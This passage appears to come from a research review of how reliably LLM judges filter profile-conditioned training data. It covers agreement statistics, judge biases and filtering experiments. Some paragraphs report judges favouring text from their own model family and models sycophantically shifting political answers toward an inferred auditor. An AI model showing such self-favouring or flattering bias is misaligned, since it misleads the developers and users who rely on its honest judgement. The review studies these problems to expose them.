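Chance agreement is how often the reader and the judge would agree if each kept the same acceptance rate but chose items at random. In the example, the reader accepts 95% and the judge 98%, so chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.932. Kappa is then 0.018/0.068, or 0.26, compared with zero for the judge that accepts everything.

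*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared training data from people and from models at equal cost, and its checks on one judge show the same effect. When choosing the more helpful of two responses, the judge agreed with a second model 84% of the time and with one human annotator 72% of the time, but the kappas were almost identical, at 0.44 and 0.43. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives about 71% for the two models and 51% for the judge and the annotator. The two models probably favoured the same side in most comparisons, so they would often have agreed by chance.

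Kappa still combines the two kinds of error, so a developer who wants to know how many poor responses a filter lets through has to count those separately.

### Repeating a judgement

Banerjee and colleagues also measured how often a judge agrees with itself. They used personas from PersonaHub to vary the requests in their synthetic data, then had Qwen3 32B choose between two responses to each request 32 times, with the order of the responses shuffled. On average, 91.9% of the votes matched the majority for helpfulness and 88.1% for summaries. Random votes would match the majority about 57% of the time, because 32 votes rarely split evenly.

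So the judge was fairly repeatable, but a judge that preferred the caricature of the nurse every time would score 100% for repeatability. Repeated voting removes random variation but can make a consistent error worse. If each vote has a 60% chance of going to the worse response in a pair, that response wins a majority of 32 votes about 84% of the time.

Banerjee and colleagues point out that self-consistency doesn't show agreement with human preferences, so two of them labelled 50 comparisons for each task as a check. They compared their labels with those of gpt-oss-20b, which evaluated the finished models. They didn't make this comparison for Qwen3 32B, which labelled the training data and is the judge the repeatability figures describe.

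The human judgments were also inconsistent. On summaries, the two annotators agreed with each other only 60% of the time (kappa 0.21), while gpt-oss-20b agreed with one annotator 78% of the time and with the other 66%. With 50 items, each percentage has a margin of error of about 12 to 14 percentage points. All the comparisons concerned helpfulness or summary quality, so they are weak evidence about profile fit.

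### Checking one model with another

A second model can expose errors that rerunning the same judge would miss. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song et al., 2025) tested whether chatbots could discover a user's unstated preferences by asking questions. After each turn, a judge decided whether the chatbot's latest answer satisfied all the preferences. To check the judge, three Claude models read each conversation and voted on whether the judge had followed its instructions.

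GPT-4o passed in 74% of conversations, GPT-4o mini in 41% and Mistral 7B in 11%. The researchers took this as support for using GPT-4o, but it shows only that GPT-4o was the best of the three. GPT-4o may have got more than 74% of individual decisions right, since a conversation can contain several. If each conversation had five decisions and a single mistake failed it, GPT-4o would have got about 94% of decisions right. No people took part in this check, so any misreading that the Claude models shared with GPT-4o would have counted as correct.

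Li and colleagues rescored their personalised responses with a second judge from a different model family. Over 10,000 paired judgements, the two judges ranked the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.945. Their scores for single responses had a correlation of 0.81, but one judge was consistently harsher, by about one point out of ten.

That difference matters a great deal for a filter with a fixed cutoff, though not for ranking models. In the earlier example with an average score of 7.5, a judge one point harsher would cut the pass rate at a cutoff of 8 from 31% to 7%.

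### Outside annotators

The best result for profile fit comes from the same project. Li and colleagues showed nine computer science graduate students a user's profile, a query and two responses, and asked them to choose the more personalised and useful response. The students gave 419 judgements, and the judge matched their majority choice 90.14% of the time, with a kappa of 0.80. Those two figures imply chance agreement of about 50%, so the high score doesn't come from one side winning nearly every comparison.

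The test was easier than filtering in other ways. The responses came from models before and after fine-tuning, which had raised one model's average score from 5.6 to as much as 7.3. Some pairs therefore probably had an obvious winner. Choosing the better of two responses also doesn't require the judge to decide whether either is good enough to keep. Because the students answered a single question about both personalisation and usefulness, a response could have won mainly by being more useful.

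*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge's scores, rather than its choices, with people's. It studied assistants that remember users' preferences, including cases where the assistant should ignore those preferences. For example, someone who likes music with a strong beat probably doesn't want it when asking for help getting to sleep. GPT-4.1 scored responses from 0 to 5 on five errors, such as ignoring a relevant preference or letting an irrelevant one restrict the answer. Two annotators used the same guidelines, and the judge's agreement with them was a weighted kappa of 0.87.

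Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The version they used squares the gap between two scores, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. This suits ratings on a scale, but it can hide a constant offset in a judge's scores, which causes trouble at a cutoff. If people's scores were spread evenly from 0 to 4 and a judge always scored one point higher, weighted kappa would be 0.80 even though the judge never gave the same score as a person.

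The judge was also given a label for how the preference should affect each answer, which a filter might not have. When GPT-4.1 had to choose the label itself for a single preference, it was right 53% of the time, compared with 95% for people. When the correct choice was to ignore the preference, it was right only 28% of the time. Without such a label, a profile-fit judge has to make this decision itself, and it could reject good answers to requests like the unit conversion if it applies a preference it should ignore.

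Recognising a person from what they say is a more basic skill. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models two turns of dialogue from novels, screenplays or educational videos and asked them to identify the second speaker or the intended audience from four or five descriptions. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time, and people were right 90.8% of the time. The test included only cases where another model, Qwen-max, gave the right answer at most 50% confidence, and most of the wrong options closely resembled the right one. The gap therefore applies to hard cases and to models from 2025 or earlier. But such cases resemble the choice between the nurse who puts duty first and her near-copy who puts choice first.

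### The people themselves

Judges score lower when they are checked against the person's own choice. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) tested this by giving judges a real person's profile and two answers to a question, then asking which answer the person had preferred or given. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. GPT-4 was right 72.8% of the time on PRISM, where participants had rated chatbot replies, and 63.5% on OpinionQA, which uses answers to Pew surveys.

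GPT-4 scored 94.6% on a set of Reddit posts, but one of the two answers in each comparison openly reflected something in the profile, so an answer that caricatured the person would also do very well. Dong and colleagues consider this task closer to text matching than to personalisation.

Even the PRISM score may have little to do with the profiles. When the researchers gave GPT-4 only the least informative attribute from each profile, it was right on 73% of comparisons (723 of 995), the same as with the full profile (720 of 991). On OpinionQA, the same change lowered its accuracy from 63% to 59%. GPT-4 could apparently match PRISM users' choices by picking the reply that most people would like, which is what a general quality judge already does.

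Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) provide further evidence for this explanation in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. They kept only PRISM comparisons that suited personalisation and on which five judge models disagreed. Llama 3.3 70B matched users' choices 54.4% of the time without their demographic details and 53.9% with them. Dong and colleagues had measured 72.2% for the earlier Llama 3 70B on comparisons without this selection. The selection makes low scores likely, but these are also the cases in which a profile-fit filter could add something to a general quality filter. Showing the judge informative examples of a user's past choices raised its accuracy to 57.8%, but this method can't be used for an invented person, who has no past choices.

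In *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fabbri, Wang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 wrote profiles of 47 people from 90 days of podcast listening, then predicted which of two recommendation lists each person would prefer. It agreed with 30 of them, disagreed with 16 and declared one tie. The paper reports 66% agreement, which counts the tie as a success. Counting it as a failure gives 64%, with a margin of error of about 14 points. These results are more modest than the paper's claim that the judge matches human judgements with high fidelity.

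For single episodes, the paper reports 75% agreement and an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.64. AUC is the chance that a judge ranks a random episode the person liked above one they didn't, and guessing gives 0.5. The two figures are compatible if both came from the same yes-or-no verdicts and about 72% of the episodes suited their listeners. The judge would then have accepted 89% of the suitable episodes but rejected only 40% of the unsuitable ones, and answering yes every time would have given 72% agreement. The figures are also compatible if only 16% of the episodes were suitable, but that seems unlikely for recommendations drawn from people's own habits.

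Outside annotators may be no better than a judge at predicting someone else's preferences. On 300 OpinionQA items, Dong and colleagues found that the majority vote of three crowd workers matched the respondent's answer 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4. A judge's agreement with outsiders therefore can't substitute for its agreement with the person. If outsiders are right on 63% of two-way choices and a judge agrees with them on 90%, the judge could be right on anywhere from 53% to 73%.

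A judge that often disagrees with people's own choices hasn't necessarily misread their profiles. Participants in the podcast study cared about particular hosts, and no judge could infer that from a profile that left them out. Such omissions matter even if a filter arguably needs to decide only whether a response suits the profile as written, because the finished assistant will serve real people with equally brief profiles. If a profile contains little about what its owner would want, a judge that scores fit confidently is relying on assumptions about people of that kind, and the filter then puts those assumptions into the training data.

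### Letting the judge abstain

Dong and colleagues also had each judge rate its certainty from 1 to 100, and split the decisions into two groups at a certainty of 80. The figures below come from their published counts. Coverage is the share of decisions in the more certain group.

| Judge and data | All decisions right | More certain decisions right | Less certain decisions right | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
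| GPT-4, PRISM | 73% | 90% | 70% | 12% |
| GPT-4, OpinionQA | 63% | 80% | 60% | 16% |
| Command R+, PRISM | 72% | 89% | 69% | 15% |
| Llama 3 70B, PRISM | 72% | 75% | 63% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5, OpinionQA | 57% | 57% | 57% | 97% |

Abstaining helped the stronger judges considerably, but it means starting with many more candidates. At 12% coverage, a developer would need about 83,000 candidates to get 10,000 confident decisions. The weaker judges were certain most of the time and gained little or nothing. The right cutoff depends on the model and the data, since Command R+ was certain about only two of 3,015 OpinionQA items.

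A profile-fit filter that keeps only a judge's confident decisions could discard the cases in which the profile matters. When given only the least informative attribute, GPT-4 still made confident judgments on 92 PRISM comparisons, and 88% of them were correct. That confidence probably came mainly from differences between the replies. Sending the uncertain cases to human readers would avoid that loss, but with GPT-4 they would have to read more than four-fifths of the pool.

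Offering a tie as a third answer is a poor substitute for letting judges abstain, because the judges rarely chose it. Fabbri and colleagues saw the same tendency, with eight ties among their listeners and one from the judge.

### What a majority label hides

When several people label an item, researchers often keep only the majority answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested what this discards. Twenty Malaysian participants marked chatbot responses as acceptable or not, with three people rating three responses to each of 107 prompts. On 85 prompts (79%), a majority approved at least two of the responses, so picking a single winner would have discarded at least one acceptable answer. The paper illustrates this with the question of when Malaysia became independent. Both 1957 and 1963 are reasonable answers, because the Federation of Malaya gained independence in 1957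 and Malaysia formed in 1963.

The 79% figure alone doesn't show that participants were applying different cultural standards. They accepted 65% of all responses, and if each rating had independently had a 65% chance of being an acceptance, about 81% of prompts would have had more than one majority-approved response. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, since some defended the discarded responses on coherent local or practical grounds. The data contained no profiles, but the same problem applies to profile fit. Suppose two of three annotators accept the response that helps the nurse see a care home as a way of doing her duty, while the third, who holds that value strictly and is most like the nurse, rejects it. The majority label is "fits", so a judge that accepts the response is scored as fully agreeing with people.

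*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measured how well judges predict such dissenters. Thirty-two trained annotators compared pairs of responses for helpfulness or harmlessness, with "neutral" as a third option. A judge with no information about the annotator matched their choices 50% of the time on helpfulness and 45% on harmlessness, against 33% for guessing. The recommended set-up added eight of the annotator's earlier decisions, with their spoken reasons, and reached 56% on helpfulness and 58% on harmlessness.

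Averaged over all the set-ups tested, though, the personalised judges did not significantly beat a rule that always predicted the annotator's own most common answer. When an annotator disagreed with the majority, the judges matched that annotator only 36% to 37% of the time, and people who dissented more often were harder to predict. He and colleagues didn't ask annotators to repeat their choices later, so some errors may reflect the annotators' own inconsistency. Even so, a judge that looks accurate on average could be much less accurate for people with uncommon views.

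### Which comparison supports which filter

| The judge agrees with | What this supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Itself | Expecting similar decisions when the filter runs again | Every decision could share the same bias |
| Another model | Swapping the judges, if they keep the same items at the chosen cutoff | Both models could make the same mistake |
| Outside annotators | Rejecting responses that ignore or contradict what the profile states | The annotators could misjudge what such a person wants |
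| The person described | Rejecting responses that the person would not want | The result may not carry over to invented profiles or other values |

The existing studies support using a judge to choose the more personalised of two responses, or to score specific errors when the data records how the profile should affect the answer. They give much weaker support for deleting every response that scores below 8 out of 10. To use that cutoff, a developer needs to know how often the judge accepts good responses and how often it accepts poor ones, separately for each value. Estimating the acceptance rate for poor responses to within ten percentage points takes about 90 poor responses. If 5% of responses are poor, people would have to read a random sample of roughly 1,800 for each value to find that many.

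For a profile of someone who puts family duty first, some of those readers should hold that value themselves. They can't report what an invented nurse would prefer, but they can rate responses to questions about their own parents, written to fit their own profiles. If a judge agrees with their ratings, the developer has more reason to trust it on this value than if it agrees with nine graduate students, but would still have to repeat the test with people who put choice first.

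## Experiments on what biases a judge's decisions

A judge can also be swayed by features unrelated to profile fit, such as the length of a response or the name of the model that wrote it. Such a bias changes the mix of values only if the feature is more common with some values than with others. Researchers usually measure a bias by varying only that feature and recording how much the verdicts change. Most of these experiments used general chatbot answers rather than profile data.

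### Order and length

A judge comparing two responses may favour the first or the second because of its position. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) traces the evidence to early work on chatbot judges, which reported high agreement with people but also preferences for certain positions, longer answers and the judge's own text.

If a pipeline shuffles the responses, an order bias adds random errors that fall evenly across values. The bias does more harm when position depends on the value, for example if the generator always writes the duty-first draft before the choice-first one. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts differ. This cancels a fixed preference for one position, but not a preference for a feature of the text, which affects both runs equally.

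Length is harder to handle because it can be part of what the profile asks for. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes judges as favouring longer responses even when shorter ones are clearer or more accurate. It says the same of reward models, which give each response a single score for use in training. The retired nurse likes plain advice, so a judge with this bias would tend to reject the short answers that suit her best. *BiasScope* (2026) defines the bias more broadly, as a preference for either longer or shorter text.

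Capping the length of answers limits the effect of length on a judge's decisions. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) allowed at most 100 words per answer when comparing opposing opinions. But answers can still differ in length below the cap, and the cap shortens responses for people who want detail. It also doesn't address bias from other features of presentation, such as fake references and rich formatting. According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, these sway people as well as judges, so a comparison with human readers might not reveal the bias.

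### Examples and cues in the judge's prompt

Developers often show a judge a few example verdicts so that it understands the task. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge decided whether answers to questions about videos were acceptable. When most of the example verdicts were "yes", the judge accepted about 82% of answers on both test sets. With more balanced sets of examples, the acceptance rates averaged about 55% and 67%. Examples skewed equally far towards "no" didn't lower the rate in the same way.

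Examples can also change a judge's scores. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) began with a problem in judging a financial assistant, where adding one example of a response worth 4 points changed the scores of unrelated responses. In a filter with a fixed cutoff, this has the same effect as unintentionally moving the cutoff.

Balancing the "yes" and "no" examples should reduce the first problem, but the examples also need to be balanced by value. If every accepted example shows someone choosing for themselves and every rejected one shows someone deferring to family, the judge may treat choosing for oneself as part of the standard.

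Cues in the text can have a similar effect. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) added positive and negative cues of seven types, including bandwagon cues about what other people think. Negative cues lowered all seven judges' scores by 0.35 to 0.65 standard deviations, while positive cues had little effect overall. In the earlier example, where scores averaged 7.5 with a standard deviation of 1, this drop would cut the pass rate at a cutoff of 8 from 31% to between 13% and 20%. None of the texts were profiles, but a profile might contain such a cue if it mentions how many people disagree with its owner. Profiles of people with unpopular views are the most likely to mention this.

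### Text from the judge's own family

Judges may favour text from their own model or related ones. This matters for pipelines such as PSYDIAL, SysGen and MiST, in which the same model writes and judges the data. Higher scores for a judge's own text aren't enough to establish this bias, because that text might actually be better.

*CAREBench* (2026), a test of how safely chatbots deal with children, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to each judge whether answers were acceptable, including answers from their own model families. Judges were modestly less likely to reject an answer from their own family, even after the analysis adjusted for each judge's overall strictness and each answering model's overall failure rate.

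*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reached a different result with a task in which models selected narrative material instead of writing it, so the judges had no writing style to recognise. Most judges gave their own selections higher average scores, but the difference disappeared after controlling for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges. Labels alone did change the scores. Most commonly, a judge scored a selection higher if it was labelled as the judge's own and lower if it was labelled as another model's, regardless of which model had made it.

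Both results could be right. If models from one family apply similar standards to answers, a judge could be lenient towards answers from another model in its family without recognising their source. In profile data, this leniency would tend to preserve the generator's habits. For example, a model that always softens advice about duty might also rate softened advice as better.

Hiding the generator's name removes the effect of labels, but style can still reveal the source. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced judges' preference for their own answers, but the preference returned when they tried to remove most of the differences in style. They suggest that models can recognise their own answers by meaning as well as wording. Rewriting responses before judging them also risks changing the advice,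 so a developer would need to check that each response still expresses the same value.

Using a judge from another developer avoids the most direct form of the bias, though some of it may remain. *Who Judges Matters* cites earlier findings that judges also favour models that behave like them, and that they still favour models from their own family when scoring against a written rubric.

### Scores that conflict with choices

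A judge can give one response a higher score and then prefer the other when it sees them together. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens on questions from two general chatbot tests. They counted a conflict if the lower-scored response won or tied, or if two responses had equal scores but the judge preferred one of them.

They also looked for contradictions among several comparisons, such as a judge preferring A to B and B to C, but not A to C. Every comparison in the baseline already used order swapping.

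| Judge | Scores conflict with choices | With TrustJudge | Sets of five responses with a contradiction | With TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 29.2% | 54.7% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 23.8% | 37.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 14.9% | 15.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 22.6% | 24.3% | 6.0% |

The five-point scale causes part of the first problem because it gives many unequal responses the same score. TrustJudge therefore has the judge use a 100-point scale and averages the scores it might give, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a judge using a 10-point scale has a 60% chance of giving one response an 8 and a 40% chance of giving it a 9. For a second response, it has a 60% chance of giving an 8 and a 40% chance of giving a 5. The most likely score is 8 for both, but the weighted averages are 8.4 and 6.8.

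To compare two responses, TrustJudge adds up the judge's probabilities for each outcome across both presentation orders. If the judge favours A by 50% to 20% in one order and B by 40% to 35% in the other, ordinary order swapping records a tie. Adding the probabilities gives A 85 points, B 60 and a tie 55, so A wins.

These changes improve a judge's consistency much more than its accuracy. For Llama 3.1 70B, contradictions in sets of five fell by more than two-thirds, while agreement with human-checked comparisons rose only from 80.4% to 81.6%. A judge that always marked down responses favoring family duty would have no contradictions for TrustJudge to remove. Averaging could even give that bias more influence. If the judge's 40% chance of giving the second response a 5 came from discomfort with its values, the response would pass a cutoff of 8 using its most likely score but fail using its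 average.

A judge's scores can conflict with its choices between responses, so a pipeline that keeps every response above a cutoff may keep different ones than a pipeline that picks the best of several, even with the same judge.

### Does a judge mark down particular values?

Radharapu and colleagues came closest to testing this. They collected about 900 contested questions, each with two defensible answers, on subjects such as moral dilemmas, political controversies and matters of taste. A model argued for each side, and another copy of the same model judged the arguments. A further copy acted as a critic to make sure that neither argument conceded to the other side. The judge either scored each argument from 0 to 10 or compared the two and could declare a tie.

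All five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were far less likely to declare a tie when comparing arguments than to give a neutral answer when asked the question directly. When they scored arguments separately, they took sides more often than when asked directly on controversial questions and matters of taste, but on moral dilemmas and social norms some models did so more often and others less. Positions that judges favoured included vegetarianism, on health and environmental grounds, and saving the larger number of people in moral dilemmas.

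A shortage of ties doesn't prove a bias towards particular values, because a judge that chose at random would never declare a tie, and a model may write better arguments for one side. Transcripts suggested that the judges gave more weight to reasoning and presentation than to the position taken. GPT-4o scored both sides very low when the researchers replaced its arguments with one-word answers, which suggests that it had little to judge without an argument. However, changing which models wrote the arguments hardly changed how often a judge declared a tie. Radharapu and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's stance is inherent, although a steady rate of ties doesn't show that the same side kept winning.

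Other experiments suggest that knowing who is involved doesn't always change a judge's decisions. *Poli-Bias* (2026) had judges score pairs of chatbot responses about international conflicts for signs of bias towards a country. Masking the countries' names in some of the pairs changed the scores only slightly. A developer could likewise hide a person's nationality from a judge when it has no bearing on the request. But the developer can't hide a value that the response is supposed to respect, such as family duty, because the judge can't assess the response without knowing that the person holds that value.

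### What a direct test would involve

None of these studies tested whether a judge scores equally faithful responses the same for profile fit when the profiles describe people with opposite values. A direct test could start with many matched pairs of profiles like those of the duty-first and choice-first nurses. For each pair, researchers would write two responses to the same request, one to fit each profile, with similar length, structure and detail.

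People who hold each value would then rate how faithful the responses are, and the researchers would keep only pairs with equal ratings. This step would rule out weak writing as the cause of a gap, which is necessary because models don't write equally well for every kind of person. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that models played characters less faithfully as the characters became less moral, and had particular trouble with traits such as "deceitful" and "manipulative".

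The judge would score each response with its own profile, and the researchers would compare pass rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between pass rates of 90% and 80%, they would need about 200 responses of each kind. For a gap between 90% and 85%, they would need nearly 700.

Scoring the responses again with the profiles swapped would help explain any gap in scores. If the judge is biased against advice based on duty, the duty-first response should still score lower. If it is biased against the person who puts duty first, the choice-first response should score lower, because it is now paired with her profile. A third round without profiles would measure the bias against duty-based advice in a general quality filter.

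### Rewarding the wrong use of a profile

A judge could distort the set that survives filtering by treating a response's visible use of the profile as proof that the response fits it, even if the judge is not biased against any value.

Models tend to use personal facts where they don't belong. Feng and colleagues tested whether people and models could tell if a stored preference applied to a request. People recognised when a preference was irrelevant 86% of the time, compared with 38% for DeepSeek-V3, 12% for GPT-5 and 6% for Qwen2.5 7B, even though the prompt told the models to consider whether each preference applied. When the prompt contained three to eight irrelevant preferences, people dismissed all of them 75% of the time, and GPT-5 never did.

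Feng and colleagues attribute this to models reusing words and styles already in their context. In one example, a user wanted a gift for a cat, but words such as "reunion" and "lively" in the stored preferences shifted the answer towards a party. They also claim that more capable models do worse, but their results only partly support this. Qwen2.5 7B, the smallest of the four models they tested, was the worst at recognising a single irrelevant preference but the best at dismissing several at once, succeeding 12% of the time.

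The most common errors in the models' answers were restricting suggestions to a stored preference when general ones would also have helped, and adding personalised suggestions to a request that didn't need them. Ignoring a relevant preference was rare, so a filter that rejects only responses that use too little of the profile targets the rarer error. A judge that rewards every visible use of the profile would favour the common errors, including the caricature of the nurse and an answer about converting pounds to kilograms that opened by praising her nursing experience.

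A response can mention an important fact without using it. *The Severance Problem* (Litvak and Liu, 2026) describes an assistant that was given facts about a fictional 67-year-old cancer survivor who wanted to refuse recommended vaccines. The assistant noted his cancer history, then drafted the letter he asked for without suggesting that he consult his oncologist. Across the five models tested, giving the assistant personal facts also raised the share of answers with invented or contradicted personal details from at most 1% to between 3.7% and 11.7%. A judge that looks only for personal detail could count some of the invented details as evidence that the response fits the profile.

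Telling a model to be careful isn't enough. In one comparison by Feng and colleagues, a reminder to consider whether preferences applied left the severity of errors almost unchanged on their test, at about 3.6 out of 5, and raised it from 1.9 to 3.3 on failures from a commercial assistant. Their own method has a model imagine how the user would have phrased the request if they had wanted a preference used, and compare this with the actual wording. It reduced severity to 2.5 on the test and 1.1 on the commercial cases.

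A fit judge could apply the same idea by deciding, before it reads the response, which parts of the profile are relevant to the request. It would still have to guess how people with a given value phrase their requests, and those guesses may be worst for values the model has rarely seen.

### Two judges, the same checklist

Litvak and Liu's main experiment shows that judges from different developers can reward different things. They tested assistants with and without facts about the user, and with and without a checklist of areas of the user's life that the assistant might not know about, such as health and dependants. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 then judged 6,000 responses. Both judges saw the user's full profile, but not which instructions the assistant had received. The figures below are averages across the five models, calculated from the published tables. The personalisation score runs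 from 1 to 5, and responses score higher for using known facts or asking about important missing ones.

| What the assistant received | Personalisation, GPT-5.2 | Personalisation, Claude Sonnet 4 | Judged harmful, GPT-5.2 | Judged harmful, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.10 | 1.92 | 14.3% | 24.9% |
| Checklist only | 2.69 | 2.05 | 5.0% | 9.1% |
| Facts only | 3.45 | 3.47 | 9.1% | 9.9% |
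| Both | 3.55 | 3.51 | 5.4% | 4.9% |

The checklist mainly led assistants to add questions about missing information. GPT-5.2 raised its personalisation score by 0.58 points for these questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 by only 0.13. Claude gave the larger increase for facts, 1.55 points compared with 1.35. A filter that uses Claude as the judge might therefore reject more responses written for short profiles, because a good response to someone who has revealed little may need to include questions. It would also reward a generator more for repeating whatever facts it has.

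Litvak and Liu describe Claude as consistently stricter on harmful advice. The averages show a large gap when assistants had no facts about the user, but almost none when they did. Claude may have blamed assistants for overlooking facts that only the judge could see. Leniency towards its own text doesn't explain the difference, since without facts or the checklist, Claude judged 14.7% of its own answers harmful, compared with 4.7% when GPT-5.2 judged them.

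Both judges also used a claim-by-claim rubric. For each request, the researchers had listed two or three facts that could make ordinary advice unsafe, and usually three to five more that a well-tailored answer should use or ask about. A list like this works well against irrelevant detail, because an answer gets no credit for mentioning the nurse's old job unless the job is listed. But the judges still weren't interchangeable, because they gave very different credit for asking questions.

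A rubric also reflects the values of the people who wrote it. By Litvak and Liu's definition, an assistant is sycophantic if it helps with a user's plan without raising any concern that could change the user's mind. That is sensible for advice about chest pain, but if a profile described someone who puts personal choice before medical advice and resents being second-guessed, a response that did what this person wanted would fail. A developer may well intend that result for a question about vaccines but not for one about caring for a parent.

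### Biases that all the judges share

Combining judges from several developers reduces errors they make independently. Suppose three judges each wrongly reject 20% of good duty-first responses. If their errors are independent, a majority vote wrongly rejects only 10.4% of them. If all three make the same mistakes, the vote still wrongly rejects 20%, and their agreement makes the result look more trustworthy.

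Requiring all the judges to agree can introduce bias. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) had two judges label 27,828 chatbot answers and excluded the 6.1% on which they disagreed from its analysis of political stances. Disagreement varied by topic, and 507 of the 806 answers on which the judges' stance scores differed by three points or more were about gun control. A filter that dropped disputed responses would tend to remove the most from the topics that divided the judges.

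Models from different developers often give similar opinions when they answer questions. *MillStone* (2025) found that the models it tested agreed almost unanimously on 26 issues, about a quarter of the total. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), all six models leaned left by default, but they moved much further right for a conservative questioner than left for a progressive one. If judging works the same way, a conservative profile might partly correct the judge's lean in a profile-fit check. A general quality check done without the profile would not have this correction.

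High agreement between judges doesn't rule out a shared bias. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), three judges placed test responses on a scale where positive scores meant left-leaning. On average, they gave a clearly left-wing response +50, a clearly right-wing one −62 and a supposedly balanced one +16. The judges agreed closely, with kappas of 0.84 to 0.91. Either the balanced response leaned left or all three judges shared a skewed idea of where the centre was, and adding a fourth judge from the same range of models might not settle which. The scores measure political position, not quality, so they don't show that the judges would mark conservative advice down.

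Choosing judges for their agreement with people can also strengthen a shared bias. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared models with three human examiners on essays from the Thai bar exam. On one disputed essay, the examiners gave scores of 1, 7 and 8, and three models gave between 5.5 and 6. None of the models tested as judges sided with the first examiner in such disputes, and more capable models were no closer to doing so. A judge that did would have agreed less with the examiners' average, so a developer picking the judge with the highest agreement would have rejected it. A judge that understood the strict view of family duty could be rejected for the same reason.

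## What training experiments show about stricter filtering

A judge's mistakes affect users only through the model trained on the data the judge kept. To measure that effect, researchers train one copy of a model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, then compare the two copies.

A filter changes the amount of data as well as its quality. Comparing the filtered set with a random sample of the same size shows only whether the filter picks better examples than chance. Comparing it with the whole pool shows whether discarding the rest was worthwhile, which it may not be even when the filter picks better examples.

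### Persona data

Two experiments used persona data, but in both the model played the person described instead of advising them.

In *Score Before You Speak*, Saggar, Darling and colleagues (2025) deliberately added worse responses to PersonaChat. They replaced nouns one at a time with guesses from a language model that couldn't see the persona, then scored each altered response by how close its meaning was to the original. This raised the number of training examples from 65,719 to 189,294. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the original responses plus the altered ones that scored above various cutoffs. As they lowered the cutoff, the model's consistency with its persona fell almost steadily. The number of training examples rose at the same time, so a shortage of data can't explain the decline.

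The researchers also tried keeping all the altered responses instead of discarding them. They put each response's score in the training prompt and later asked the model for responses with the top score. The results were best or second best on nearly every measure. Four people rated this model's persona consistency at 2.86 out of 3, compared with 2.58 for a model trained only on the original responses.

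A developer could label profile-conditioned responses with fit scores in the same way, but this wouldn't remove a judge's bias. Saggar and colleagues scored each response against a known good one, and no such reference exists for an invented nurse. If a judge gave low scores to advice based on family duty, a model trained on those scores would learn to avoid such advice when asked for a top-scoring response.

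The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Kuaishou, describes a filter that deletes items from a game character's profile if none of the character's lines reflect them. The number of conversations stays the same. A model trained on the trimmed profiles stayed in character better than one trained on the full profiles, which supports the report's argument that unused items add noise.

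With the generic care-home response, though, this filter would delete almost all of the nurse's profile, including her belief about duty. The remaining pair would be consistent, and a count of surviving items would not show the loss. Rewriting the response instead would keep that belief in the data.

### Smaller filtered sets against larger pools

Most other comparisons use data without profiles, and several favour filtering. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained a model to carry out tasks on websites. The model completed 41.5% of 381 test tasks when trained on only the 2,322 examples that a judge considered successful, and 37.0% when trained on all 2,999.

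*ALFA* (2025), which trains models to ask patients useful questions, uses a check similar to the one in ComPASS and closer to profile fit. A generator rewrites questions to make them better or worse in a chosen respect. The filter then drops a pair if a judge's ratings don't match the intended change. Dropping 13.9% of the pairs raised the larger model's diagnostic accuracy from 86.1% to 88.1%.

Revising flawed examples may help more than rejecting them. *SIGMA* (2026) builds training tasks from a written specification of how a model should behave, then revises each one using a judge's feedback until it passes. Training on the first drafts instead of the revised tasks raised the rate of misaligned behaviour on one test from 9.0% to 20.3%. Both sets came from the same generation runs, so a difference in quantity probably doesn't explain the result. However, the experiment can't separate the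 effect of checking from the effect of rewriting.

In *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback* (2025), which used general instructions, a model trained on about 4,000 examples chosen by GPT-4o mini did better than one trained on random samples. It nearly matched a model trained on the full set, which was more than twice as large. The paper suggests that the rejected responses still held useful information.

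The benefit of filtering depends on the data, even when the dataset size is fixed. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), a report on a model trained to act as a judge, compared examples selected by a reward model with random samples of the same size, such as 20,000 of each. Selection helped considerably on some datasets and much less on others.

### How much preference data to remove

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. Each item in this data has two responses to a request and a label for the better one. Some methods used GPT-4o to check the labels. Others used reward models, relying either on the gap between the two responses' scores or on a vote among models about which response was better. The rest used simpler rules, such as keeping the most complex requests. Several methods had two versions, one that removed suspect pairs and one that swapped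 their labels.

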